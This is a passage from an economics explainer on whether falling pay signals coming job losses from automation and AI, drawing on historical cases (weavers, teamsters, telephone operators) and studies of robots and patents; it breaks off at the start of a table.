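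The markdown is the gap between the $50 and the paycheck. It widens when workers have fewer other jobs to go to, because an employer that pays badly then loses fewer people. Azar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which departures became less responsive to pay as outside options worsened, and more responsive when labor markets tightened. They find that departures from exposed occupations became less responsive to pay after ChatGPT's release. Moves between employers also fell in those occupations, while moves out of work did not increase.

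In this account, pay can fall a long way before anyone loses a job, and job losses may never come. But workers' outside options have to worsen first, most likely because other firms have cut hiring or lowered their offers. For the occupation as a whole, pay would then fall after vacancies do and before any layoffs, so a forecaster could get an earlier signal by counting job openings.

### A machine that nobody has installed

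Automation can also strengthen the employer's bargaining position. Suppose a bookkeeper's work is worth $50 an hour to the firm and the bookkeeper could earn $30 elsewhere, so they split the difference and agree on $40. If software could do the work well enough to leave the firm $6 an hour after costs, the firm would still prefer the bookkeeper, but pay would fall to (50 + 30 − 6) / 2, or $37. If the software improved until it would leave the firm $20 an hour, pay would fall to $30. Beyond that point no wage suits both sides, and the firm switches to the software. Pay has then fallen by 25% before the first bookkeeper loses a job, which makes this mechanism at least as strong a case as any other for wages as an early warning.

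*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) includes this threat in a model of the US economy. Firms in the model post vacancies and search for workers, which is slow and costly. If a firm can't find someone, it can automate the position instead. Employers therefore lose less when a vacancy goes unfilled, so workers have to settle for lower pay.

The labor share of the US business sector outside farming fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), which Leduc and Liu wrote for general readers, uses an earlier version of the model to estimate that the share would have been about 59.5% at the end of 2018 if automation had stayed at its long-run average. On that estimate, automation explains half of the decline. Without it, productivity would have grown less, but wages would have grown more.

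Leduc and Liu fitted the model to unemployment, vacancies, real wage growth and productivity growth from 1985 to 2018. None of these directly measures automation or the threat of it. They infer both from what it takes for the model to match these data, so the 3.5 points depend heavily on the model being right.

In the model, the option to automate makes firms more willing to create jobs, because they can automate a vacancy that attracts no suitable worker. Total employment rises while pay lags behind productivity. If AI works this way, falling relative pay would be a misleading predictor of job losses. Firms in the model also automate more in good times than in bad, so the threat of automation holds pay back most when workers would normally win large raises. The effect would show up as missing raises during a boom, which are harder to notice than pay cuts in a slump.

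The bargaining account is weakest in assuming that pay changes whenever either side's bargaining position does. Davis and Krolikowski found that employers and workers almost never discuss changing pay, even when a layoff is approaching. The threat of replacement by AI therefore probably affects pay mostly through raises that workers do not ask for and through starting pay.

Lower pay also reduces the incentive to automate. If software would cost a firm $34 an hour, replacing a bookkeeper saves $6 an hour when the bookkeeper earns $40 but only $1 when the bookkeeper earns $35, which may not cover the cost of switching. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this effect, but with job losses coming first. Firms take the going wage as given and automate, the displaced workers add to the pool of job seekers, and only then does pay fall and discourage further automation. The paper supports the link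 between unemployment and pay with a well-known finding from more than a dozen countries that wages are lower where unemployment is higher. In this model, falling pay is a sign of job losses that have already happened. Where pay is slow to adjust, this effect does little to limit automation.

### Jobs that pay above the going rate

Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, because of a union contract, a licensing rule, or an employer who pays extra so that people work hard and stay. Economists call the excess a rent, which does not include higher pay for dangerous work or rare skills. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that these are the jobs firms most want to automate.

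In a simple example, equally capable people do two jobs. One pays $30 an hour and the other $40, and a machine could do either for $35. The firm automates the $40 job, and the worker who held it takes a $30 job, a 25% pay cut. The economy also loses, because it now spends $35 an hour on work that someone whose time is worth $30 could do.

In its simplest form, their wage equation for a group of workers, such as men of a certain age and education, adds a term to the two effects from the task model:

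Δ log average pay = productivity effect − displacement effect − (*r* − 1) × *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the group's work that firms automate, and *r* is pay in the automated jobs divided by the group's average pay. For simplicity, everyone in the group is equally skilled. If automation takes 10% of the group's work, in jobs that paid 20% more than average, the extra term lowers average pay by another 2%. Only the group itself bears this loss, whereas part of the loss from displacement spreads to other groups, because the displaced group's workers become cheaper and win some of their tasks.

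Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for the effect in US data from 1980 to 2016. They used three signs of a rent, which were pay differences between industries and occupations that workers' characteristics do not explain, how much people lose after a layoff, and how rarely people quit. They estimate that automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives, and that this explains a fifth of the relative wage decline among the groups most exposed to automation. The losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within a group. The theory predicts this pattern because people at the bottom have no premium to lose and machines may be unable to do some of the best-paid jobs. The lost rents also canceled 60–90% of the productivity gain from automation.

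Everyone in this model finds another job, so total employment does not change. Whether a researcher sees lost jobs or lower pay therefore depends on how the data are grouped. Data by occupation show well-paid jobs disappearing, while data by demographic group show steady employment and lower average pay. An individual worker loses the job first and takes a pay cut in the next one. The estimates cover 36 years and cannot show which change came first within a year or two.

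The model also treats the premium as fixed, so a firm never responds to a new machine by cutting the $40 job to $34 and keeping the worker. In Leduc and Liu's model, by contrast, the threat of automation lowers pay while people keep their jobs. The Illinois survey offers some support for Acemoglu and Restrepo on this point. People who had earned more than similar workers were much more willing to take a pay cut to save their jobs, which suggests they knew they had a premium to lose. Their employers rarely asked them to take one.

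### The order each mechanism predicts

Several of these mechanisms can operate in one occupation at the same time, and some look the same in aggregate data. For example, fewer rival offers and the threat of automation both lower pay while employment holds steady, so distinguishing them requires more detailed data.

| Mechanism | What moves first | What follows | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
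| Pay is flexible and workers are slow to leave | Pay falls sharply | Employment falls over years while pay partly recovers | Starting pay and headcount in the same occupation over several years |
| Employers avoid pay cuts | Hiring falls, then layoffs may rise | Relative pay slips through small raises | Monthly hires and layoffs, the share of workers without a raise, and bonuses counted apart from base pay |
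| Fewer rivals are hiring | Vacancies fall, then pay | Jobs may remain | Job-to-job transitions and the separation elasticity |
| Employers could automate but have not | Pay lags productivity | Jobs remain until the machine is worth more to the firm than keeping the worker | Pay and productivity at firms that could automate, before they do |
| Displaced workers compete for other jobs | Employment falls | Pay falls and automation slows | Unemployment and pay in the places and occupations where displaced workers look for work |
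| Firms automate jobs that pay a premium | Well-paid jobs disappear | Average pay falls while total employment holds | Records that follow people from a lost job to the next, and pay changes at each percentile of a group |

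## Occupations that machines replaced before computers

Pay followed a different pattern in each of three occupations that machines eliminated. In Britain, handloom weavers' pay collapsed about 25 years before their numbers fell. In the United States, teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, got unusually large raises shortly before trucks replaced them. American telephone operators lost their jobs city by city, almost overnight in each, and economists have found no clear effect on pay.

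### Handloom weavers

Cotton cloth is made by spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. Machines transformed spinning first. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours in 1780 and only 300 by about 1795. Weavers still worked by hand, mostly at home, and the cheap yarn created more work for them. Cotton machinery therefore made weavers better off at first, and they enjoyed a golden age from about 1780 to 1800.

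Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, farmers had to raise wages to get the workers they needed.

Then weavers' pay fell for a generation. These are average weekly earnings in Bolton, a weaving town in Lancashire, and the food they would buy (a shilling was 12 pence):

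| Years | Weekly earnings | Pounds of wheat flour | Or pounds of oatmeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26s 8d | 100 | 142 |
| 1804–1811 | 20s 0d | 79 | 115 |
| 1811–1818 | 14s 7d | 60 | 79 |
| 1818–1825 | 8s 9d | 48 | 64 |
| 1825–1832 | 6s 4d | 38 | 48 |

*Handloom Weavers*, on the history website Spartacus Educational, gives a lower average wage for weavers but also shows a fall, from 21 shillings in 1802 to 14 in 1809. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that weavers' real pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820. They draw on data that Robert Allen and other economic historians had used, and they see little disagreement about the basic facts.

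The pay of Britain's handloom cotton weavers fell for more than 25 years before job losses began, and the number of weavers grew for most of that time. The estimates that historians usually cite, which go back to the statistician George Henry Wood, put their number at about 184,000 in 1806, 240,000 in both 1820 and 1830, 123,000 in 1840 and 43,000 in 1850.

Power looms were too few to explain the early part of the fall in hand weavers' pay. Edmund Cartwright invented one in 1785, but Britain had only about 2,400 in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820. Spartacus Educational reports that a boy at a power loom could weave three and a half pieces of cloth while a skilled hand weaver wove one. At that rate, the power looms of 1813 did the work of about 8,400 hand weavers, or some 4% of the trade, and those of 1820 the work of 49,000. By 1820, a hand weaver's weekly pay in Bolton bought only about half as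 much flour as it had around 1800.

The early fall more likely happened because so many people became weavers. Cottontown, a local history site, says high wages attracted so many people to the trade that competition among them drove pay down. Pay could fall while employment grew because the supply of labor had increased, not because demand had dropped. War with France, which lasted for most of 1793 to 1815, also disrupted trade, and peace left many former soldiers looking for work. But Bolton's weavers were already earning a quarter less in 1804–1811, so the end of the war can only have made an existing decline worse.

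Machines had more effect after hand weavers' pay had already fallen. By 1833 Britain had about 100,000 power looms, enough to do the work of 350,000 hand weavers. The looms kept hand weavers' pay from recovering, and in the 1830s people left the trade in large numbers. Even then, low pay slowed the switch to machines. *The Industrial Revolution* describes how, around 1840, employers could still make cheap cloth by hand because they paid the weavers so little.

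There isn't enough evidence to divide the fall in weavers' wages into exact shares, but the dates suggest that crowding in the trade caused most of the early fall and machines most of the later fall. Someone who concluded from the wages of 1809 that machines were about to replace weavers would have predicted the outcome correctly but mistaken the reason wages were falling.

Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on power. British workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. In 1807 more than 130,000 people signed a petition for a minimum wage, but the House of Commons rejected the idea. With few other jobs to go to, weavers could not stop the decline.

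Even experts could be slow to react to falling pay. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo rejected a colleague's argument that machinery could reduce demand for labor, and in 1819 he told Parliament that it did not. He changed his mind in print only in 1821, after the pay of Bolton's weavers had been falling for well over a decade. Acemoglu and Johnson think he formed his earlier view when weaving was doing well and displaced spinners easily found work at the loom. They think the weavers' protests probably helped to change it.

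### Teamsters and the motor truck

People who choose a trade care about what it will pay in twenty years as well as what it pays now. If they expect machines to take it over, they may want extra pay to enter it. Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Obsolescence Rents*, build a model of this choice. Each person works for two periods, one young and one old, and at first can choose an occupation only once. Everyone knows that a new technology will cut demand for one occupation, but nobody knows when. In each period it has the same chance of arriving. A young person enters the occupation if

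pay now + δ × expected pay later > (1 + δ) × *θ*

Pay here means pay above what the person could earn elsewhere, δ is the weight the person gives to later income relative to current income, and *θ* is the person's dislike of the work, expressed in money.

Suppose other jobs pay $100 a day and there is a 30% chance that a machine will cut this occupation's pay to $60 in the second half of a career. This example leaves out δ and *θ* for simplicity. A young person who avoids the occupation earns 100 + 100 = 200 over the two periods. One who enters earns *w* in the first period, then has a 70% chance of earning *w* and a 30% chance of earning 60 in the second. The two choices pay the same on average when 1.7 × *w* + 18 = 200, so the occupation has to pay about $107. The extra $7 is the obsolescence rent, which arises because young people stay away and employers who still need the work done must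 compete for the remaining workers.

In the model, pay is highest while workers expect the technology and lowest just after it arrives, when the occupation still has too many people for the remaining work. Pay then recovers a little as older workers retire, but not to its original level. Employment falls when people begin to expect the technology and again when it arrives.

Cavounidis and colleagues then let some people change jobs mid-career. An older worker from another occupation can safely take the $107, because they have only one period left to work and already know whether the machine has arrived. Older people therefore enter the occupation while young people stay out, so its workforce ages before machines do any of its work. If everyone could switch jobs freely, nobody would risk getting stuck and the rent would disappear.

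Teamsters are the main test case. Cavounidis and colleagues argue that by about 1910 motor trucks were clearly coming, but that the timing depended on better roads and cheaper vehicles. The First World War sped up the change, because factories built thousands of trucks for the armies and many of them later reached the civilian market.

| Year | Male teamsters in the US | Registered trucks | Pay compared with similar trades |
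|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 421,983 | about 10,000 | no data |
| 1916 | no data | 250,000 | last year of the 1913–16 baseline |
| 1919 | no data | no figure | 8% above baseline |
| 1920 | 350,657 | just over 1 million | more than a tenth below baseline |
| 1930 | 177,815 | about 3.5 million (1929) | below baseline |

Employment fell first, by 17% between 1910 and 1920. Relative pay did not fall until 1920, when it dropped by almost 20% in one year. About half of the remaining jobs disappeared over the next decade. Anyone who read the raises of 1917–19 as a sign of health would have been misled. The pay cut of 1920 was a more useful warning because most of the job losses came after it, although the census does not show when in the decade they occurred.

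The ages of people entering and leaving fit the model well. Workers who were 20 in 1910 were about two-thirds as likely to become teamsters within ten years as workers who were 20 in 1900, and those who already were teamsters were about 80% as likely to stay. Among the oldest workers, the rates of entering and staying both rose. That is hard to explain if people stay in a dying trade only because they know no other. General laborers, the comparison group, showed no similar pattern.

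The evidence on pay is weaker. It consists of union wage scales from five cities and starts in 1913, after the period of anticipation had begun. The 8% rise is only marginally significant, and it happened during a war that might have raised demand for hauling. Cavounidis and colleagues answer that rail freight was flat from 1916 to 1920 apart from a dip in 1919, but rail freight is an imperfect guide to local deliveries. They concede that teamsters' higher pay may partly reflect an older and more experienced workforce. Five of the seven comparison trades are building trades, so a change in construction could have affected the pay gap, though the pattern is similar when they compare teamsters with all trades.

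An earlier version of the paper, by Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2023), adds dressmakers and milliners, whom factory-made clothing displaced. The number of dressmakers and milliners working outside factories grew quickly until 1900, leveled off, and collapsed after 1910, and the workforce aged. No wage data exist to show whether they too earned a rent.

### Occupations that computers threatened

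In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the chance that computers would replace each of 702 US occupations by 2030. Cavounidis and colleagues used this well-known forecast to test whether the pattern holds more widely. They followed the 301 largest occupations that they could match in a government household survey from 2005 to 2019, and estimated how employment, weekly earnings and average age changed with the forecast risk, adjusting for occupation and year as Edlich and Slok do.

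| Certain replacement compared with no risk, difference per year | All 301 occupations | 152 occupations with no large shock |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −3.5% | −2.0% |
| Weekly earnings | +0.37% | +0.22% |
| Average age of workers | +0.064 years | +0.055 years |

The right-hand column keeps only occupations that grew from 2005 to 2013 and then shrank by no more than about 18%. This subset matters because the model describes occupations where machines have not yet replaced workers. In these occupations too, higher risk went with slower employment growth, faster pay growth and an older workforce. In the full sample, the pay difference adds up to about 5% over 14 years, and the employment difference to about 39%.

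Part of the pay effect comes from a change in who does these jobs. When Cavounidis and colleagues used records of individual workers in the 152 occupations and adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, the effect over the whole period shrank by more than half and lost statistical significance. The adjustment hardly changed the effect for 2013–2019 alone. Among people who stayed in the same occupation between two surveys, pay grew about 0.25% a year faster in an occupation certain to be replaced than in one with no risk, so a change in the mix of workers does not explain the whole effect.

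Pay could also rise as employment falls for reasons other than fear of the future. The remaining work may become more expert, as it did for Autor and Thompson's accounting clerks, whose pay rose while their employment fell. The pattern may also reflect low-paid jobs, many of which Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk. Low pay rose unusually fast in the late 2010s, when unemployment was low and many states raised their minimum wages. Workers' age helps to separate fear of the future from these alternatives, since neither alternative gives older workers a special reason to enter an occupation.

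Truck driving prompted the research, but Cavounidis and colleagues could not establish that truck drivers' pay was unusually high or that their employment was falling, because the results depended on the data source and the comparison group. However, between 2005–06 and 2015–18, entry into truck driving fell sharply among people aged 30 to 45, compared with similar occupations, and rose among many older workers.

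### Telephone operators

In 1920 telephone companies employed about 4% of young, white, American-born working women as operators. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. With mechanical switching, callers used a dial and machines made the connection. The technology dates to the 1880s, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), but AT&T, which dominated the industry, began adopting it only in the late 1910s and took until 1978 to finish.

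*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses this slow rollout as an experiment. Smaller cities usually switched all at once, on a known date. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles, then compared 261 cities that had switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that had not, all with populations of 100,000 or less in 1920.

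The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a local switch to dial service. It had been growing moderately until then, because AT&T automated where its network was expanding. Neither local employment nor the national total was therefore an early indicator of the losses. The telephone industry had 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, when almost a third of AT&T's telephones already had dials. By 1940 it had 153,000.

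Because women often changed their names at marriage, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to link about 27,000 operators to the next census ten years later. They matched most of these operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhood. After a switch, operators were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women who kept working were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would have had without the switch. The 5% compares the typical pay of occupations, since the census recorded no individual wages before 1940.

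Later cohorts of young women did better. Their employment rate in the affected cities did not fall measurably, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small loss. More of them became secretaries and typists, often in industries that had not employed such workers locally before, and more worked in restaurants. The youngest group, aged 16 to 20, worked in occupations that paid about 2% less. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment fell after a switch, so the recovery depended on demand from other employers.

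Feigenbaum and Gross could test pay only with the 1940 census, which recorded wages for 1939. They compared young women's weekly wages in cities that had switched just before and just after that year, and also compared young women with older women and with men. They found no systematic decline, but their estimates could not rule out changes of 10% in either direction, so they could have missed a loss as large as the 6.7% that Edlich and Slok report for AI-exposed occupations. The data also cannot show whether operators' pay changed in the years before a switch.

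Telephone operators' pay probably didn't rise the way teamsters' pay did. AT&T needed two to three years to prepare an exchange, and local newspapers covered the change, so many operators must have known about it in advance. But up to 40% of them left in a typical year. A woman who expected to stay for two or three years risked little by taking a job that might disappear in five, so the company would not have needed to pay her extra. In the model of Cavounidis and colleagues, this is the case where people can change jobs freely and the rent disappears.

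### When pay falls early, and when it rises

Pay fell early among weavers because newcomers could take up the trade quickly, existing weavers had few other ways to earn a living, and hardly anyone foresaw how far machines would go. Spinners had just been through mechanization and found plenty of work at the loom, which misled people about what machines would do to weavers. The later decline resembles the bookkeeper example with slow exit, but without the early recovery in pay. In Bolton, weavers' pay was still falling around 1830, when few had left the trade and power looms were multiplying.

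Pay rises early only if workers can see the decline coming and young people have other choices. Both were true for teamsters. Among those who left the occupation in the 1920s, about 13% of 26-to-35-year-olds became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 5% of 56-to-65-year-olds. Entering the occupation must also carry a risk of getting stuck in it. High turnover among telephone operators reduced that risk, which probably kept a rent from appearing.

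If the same conditions matter for AI, changes in pay mean different things in different occupations. Online freelance work that anyone can take up within weeks looks more like weaving, so pay there may fall early, although an influx of newcomers may also lower it. In a profession that takes years of training, students who have read about AI can choose another subject, so pay can rise even if the profession's future is bleak, particularly if its workers are getting older.

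Age is also an ambiguous signal. The share of telephone operators who were young women fell from 69% in 1920 to 28% in 1940, largely because machines took over the simple local calls and left work that needed experience. When young workers disappear from an occupation, including one exposed to AI, they may be avoiding it or employers may have stopped hiring them. Employers have to raise starting pay if young people are staying away, but not if the employers have stopped hiring, so pay should help to tell the two apart.

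These cases do not show how often wage changes correctly predict replacement. Economists study weavers, teamsters and operators because machines replaced them, and few people write about trades that survived for decades after a slump in pay, so the false alarms cannot be counted. Wars also overlapped with the wage changes among weavers and teamsters, and a census taken every ten years cannot show which of two events within a decade came first. The study of 301 modern occupations avoids choosing cases by their outcome because it starts from a forecast. But it estimates a pay premium of only about 5% over 14 years between an occupation with no risk and one facing certain replacement, which is too small to detect reliably in a single occupation's wage data.

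## Studies of industrial robots and computers

Economists can study the automation of the 1990s and 2000s with tax and social security records that follow millions of people from year to year. Most of their studies concern industrial robots, reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble or pack without an operator. The number of robots in the United States grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007, to about one per thousand workers, according to MIT Sloan. In these studies, employment usually fell at least as much as pay, often because employers hired fewer people. None of them shows pay clearly falling before employment.

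### Robots across US regions

The available figures count robots by country and industry, not by town. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs*, therefore compared local labor markets by the robots that their mix of industries would lead one to expect:

expected robots in a region = sum over industries of (share of the region's workers in the industry × robots added nationally per thousand workers in that industry)

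If car makers nationwide add 50 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, a region with a tenth of its workers in car plants gets a score of 5.

"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets," a 2017 working paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population with a job by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. About 60% of the population had a job, so employment fell by roughly 0.3% to 0.6%. This is similar to the percentage fall in wages, as would be expected with a labor supply elasticity of about 1. The regions that later got the most robots showed no unusual trend in wages or employment before 1990, so local forecasters could not have used either as an early warning.

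Robots can also lower people's future earnings without changing their current earnings. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, used 18 million resumes to track moves between occupations. They combined these moves with local wages to estimate a "career value", the lifetime earnings that someone in a given occupation and place can expect. One more robot per thousand workers lowered career value by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Two-thirds of the loss came from lower wages, and the rest from fewer moves into better-paid occupations, such as from production work into management. People with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most.

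Between 2000 and 2016, rising wages added about $16,100 to the average career value across the United States, while worsening chances of moving up reduced it by $12,500. Much of this loss would not have shown up in wage data alone, and robots explain only part of it. Petrova and colleagues suggest tracking moves between occupations to spot disruption early, but they did not test whether such moves change before pay or employment.

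### Germany lost jobs that young people would have taken

By 2014, Germany had about 7.6 robots per thousand workers, compared with 1.6 in the United States. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same method to 402 German counties. To separate the effect of robots from that of other troubles in German industry, they predicted each German industry's robot use from the same industry's robot use in other rich countries.

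Between 1994 and 2014, one more robot per thousand workers reduced a county's manufacturing employment by 0.47%, or 1.7 jobs per robot. Services gained about as many jobs, mostly in firms that serve other businesses, so total employment did not change. Average pay in manufacturing fell by 0.11%, about a quarter as much as manufacturing employment.

The German records show where each person worked in 1994 and in 2014, which allowed Dauth and colleagues to split the lost manufacturing jobs by the kind of worker who would have held them:

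| People in manufacturing jobs in 2014 | Effect of one more robot per thousand workers, as % of 1994 manufacturing employment |
|---|---|
| In manufacturing in 1994, still at the same plant | +0.17 |
| In manufacturing in 1994, now at a different plant | −0.25 |
| Started work after 1994 | −0.25 |
| Out of work in 1994 | −0.09 |
| Came from another sector or region | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.47 |

People who already worked in manufacturing account for only a sixth of the loss. They became more likely to stay at their plant, often in a different occupation, and less likely to move to another plant. Employers cut jobs mainly by not replacing people who left. Young people took service jobs instead, and more of them went to university rather than into an apprenticeship. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar drop in hiring in their payroll data on AI.

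The estimates are less certain than they appear in the table. Counties with similar industries tend to have similar economic outcomes. After adjusting for this, the increase in people staying at their plant is statistically significant, but the total loss of manufacturing jobs and the fall in manufacturing pay are not.

### Did German workers trade pay for job security?

The same team's conclusions about pay changed between versions of the research. In *German Robots* (2017), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues concluded that workers had kept their jobs at the cost of lower wages. They compared two workers earning €120.70 a day, one in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot exposure and one at the 25th. The more exposed worker earned €0.31 less a day, which added up to €1,867 over twenty years. Five extra days of employment offset about €600 of that. For a worker at the 90th percentile compared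 with one at the 10th, the total loss was almost €16,000.

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues suggested that unions and works councils, which represent employees inside German firms, had accepted lower pay in return for job security. German unions had made similar bargains before, and some contracts contain opening clauses that let a struggling firm depart from the agreed terms to save jobs. In *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), they still described lower wage growth as the price of stability. By 2021 they reported that average earnings had hardly changed and that people who stayed at their plant had gained.

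That gain came entirely from extra time at the plant, so there is no sign that daily pay went up. In the 2021 estimates, the worker at the 75th percentile spent 171 more days (47% of a year) at the original plant over twenty years than the worker at the 25th, and earned more there by 43% of a year's pay.

Across all employers, the more exposed worker was employed for about 30 more days but earned less, by 8.7% of a year's pay. This implies that daily pay was about 1% lower, close to the 2017 estimate for the same difference in robots. The biggest change was in the margin of error. The 2017 version treated workers in the same industry but different German states as separate evidence. The 2021 version treats each of 20 industries as a single case, which is more cautious because everyone in an industry has the same exposure score. The standard error on earnings is almost four times as large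 as in the 2017 version, and the loss can no longer be distinguished from zero.

The evidence for this exchange is more convincing for machine operators, whose work robots took over most directly. Over twenty years, operators at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots lost about 41% of one year's earnings compared with those at the 25th, a statistically significant loss. In 2017 Dauth and colleagues found that workers with apprenticeship training lost earnings mainly through lower pay in jobs they kept.

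Workers also had more job security where unions were strong. In regions with above-median union membership, robots increased the number of people staying at their plant by twice as much as elsewhere, and manufacturing lost a third as many jobs. It would be more plausible that workers accepted lower pay in exchange for job security if pay had also fallen more in those regions, but this comparison covers only employment.

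The 2017 version also contains the best hint about timing. Dauth and colleagues found no notable job losses from the robots of 1994–2004, although those robots had already reduced existing workers' pay. In 2004–2014 robots reduced total employment, and their effect on pay was more than twice as large. A forecaster who had seen the first decade's pay figures might have expected the second decade's job losses. But each estimate links robots to changes in the same ten years, so the later robots may just have done more harm. Two decades in one country are also very little evidence that pay falls before employment does.

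### Dutch firms that automate

Regional studies can't show what happens inside a firm when it buys the machines. *What happens to workers at firms that automate* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) uses a direct measure of Dutch firms' spending on automation. The 2020 draft covers private firms outside finance from 2000 to 2016. Firms tend to spend on automation in bursts, so researchers can compare workers' careers before and after each burst.

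After a burst, people who already worked at the firm became more likely to leave. Over five years they lost income equal to 9% of one year's earnings. The loss came from working fewer days. If days explain all of it, the average worker worked about 33 fewer days over the five years. In *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version that put the loss at 8%, Bessen and colleagues found little change in wage rates. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only part of the lost income.

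Older workers, those with a middle level of education, and those at small firms lost more. The losses built up gradually and affected far fewer people than a mass layoff does. Spending on computers caused no such losses.

Employment in these firms changed but pay barely did, so wage rates would have shown almost nothing before or after the machines arrived. The comparison may miss effects outside the automating firm. Petrova and colleagues note that firms that adopt robots often grow, possibly at the expense of competitors. A rival that loses business may freeze pay or cut jobs without buying a robot.

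### New technology and individual earnings

In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) studied a much wider range of technologies in the United States by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of tasks. They used GPT-4 to classify each occupation's tasks as routine or non-routine. They counted an important patent as labor-saving if it resembled an occupation's routine tasks and labor-augmenting if it resembled the non-routine ones. A patent for an automated parking payment system, for example, is labor-saving for parking attendants. Because firms in different industries patent at different times, the researchers could compare people in the same occupation across industries.

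Employment again fell more than earnings. Over ten years, employment in occupations at the 90th percentile of labor-saving exposure fell by 2.7% to 3.9% compared with occupations at the median, while average earnings fell by 0.7% to 1.7%.

The results look different for individuals. Kogan and colleagues linked a government survey to social security earnings records from 1978 to 2016, so they could follow people even after a change of employer or occupation. Exposed workers earned 2.2% to 2.9% less over the next five years, whereas the occupation averages imply a fall of only 0.4% over the same time. (In their conclusion they put the ratio at more than ten, but these figures support a ratio of between five and seven. The two measures also differ slightly, since one adds up earnings over five years and the other compares two dates.)

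A small rise in job loss explains around half of the average fall in earnings. Kogan and colleagues count a job as lost if someone changes employer and has earnings growth in the bottom fifth that year. Exposure raised the chance of this over five years by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 17%, and the people affected earned about 60% less. Labor-saving technology hurt people of every age and pay level about equally.

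In occupations exposed to labor-augmenting technology, employment grew and average earnings hardly changed, but existing workers' earnings fell by 1% to 1.7%. Newcomers earned 2.4% to 4.1% more than comparable existing workers had earned before. The best-paid 5% of existing workers lost 4.6% of their earnings, probably because their skills were specific to the older technology. Forecasters looking at employment and average pay would have thought these occupations were healthy, and pay for new hires would have made them look even healthier.

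These losses are relative effects. Kogan and colleagues also found that earnings rose for other workers in industries where technology improved faster, including workers whose own tasks the technology did not affect.

### Why average pay can rise when skills lose value

The gap between the 0.4% and the 2.2% to 2.9% probably comes from a composition effect. Suppose a worker's pay equals their amount of skill times the price employers pay per unit of skill, which economists call the skill price. Four bookkeepers have different amounts of skill, and anyone can earn $19 an hour in other work. Software then lowers the skill price by 15%, from $10 to $8.50.

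| Bookkeeper | Units of skill | Hourly pay before | Pay offered after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | $20.00 | $17.00 | Leaves for $19 |
| Ben | 2.2 | $22.00 | $18.70 | Leaves for $19 |
| Carla | 3.0 | $30.00 | $25.50 | Stays |
| Dev | 3.8 | $38.00 | $32.30 | Stays |
| Average in the occupation | | $27.50 | $28.90 | Up 5% |

Average pay rises by 5% although every bookkeeper's skill has lost 15% of its value and half the jobs have gone. Ana and Ben earned the least, so losing them raises the average by $6.50, while the cut in Carla's and Dev's pay lowers it by $5.10. Researchers who follow all four people, including the two who left, find that pay fell by 12.9%.

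Kogan and colleagues write the change in average pay as a sum of this kind:

change in average pay ≈ stayers' share of the wage bill × change in stayers' pay + entrants' share of workers × their pay gap − leavers' share of workers × their pay gap

A pay gap here is the percentage by which a group earns more or less than the average. Ana and Ben had negative gaps, so the average rose when they left. Changes in the kind of worker an employer hires affect the average in the same way, through the entrants' term.

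The bias can also go in the other direction. If the skill price stays at $10 and the firm lays off Carla and Dev because they cost the most, average pay falls from $27.50 to $21, or 24%, with no change in anyone's pay rate. Automation that targets jobs paying a rent could produce this pattern. An analyst who saw only the average would mistake the layoffs for a large pay cut.

*Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) finds that changes in the demographic mix of workers hid part of the change in occupations' pay in US data for 1980–2018. Wages grew faster in occupations whose work became more distinctive, and this relationship was stronger after adjusting for the demographic mix. Changes in distinctiveness account for more than 10% of the differences between occupations in adjusted wage growth.

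Adjusting for age and education helps only if they capture the skill that matters. Ana and Dev could be the same age and have the same degree but differ in that skill. Following the same people over time is better, but the experience they gain can hide part of a fall in the price of their skill. If Carla's skill grows by 3% a year while its price falls by 15% over three years, her pay falls by only about 7%.

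Economists have developed ways to separate skill prices from growth in workers' skills. *The Performance of Recent Methods for Estimating Skill Prices in Panel Data* (2021) tests several of these methods on simulated workers, whose true skill prices are known. One version also allows for changes in an occupation's appeal apart from pay, since people may accept less money for better conditions. Estimates for real workers can't be checked this way because no dataset records their true skill prices.

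### What annual data can show about timing

Most of these studies measure change over so many years that they cannot show whether pay or employment moved first.

| Study | Period over which it measures change | Separates pay from time worked? |
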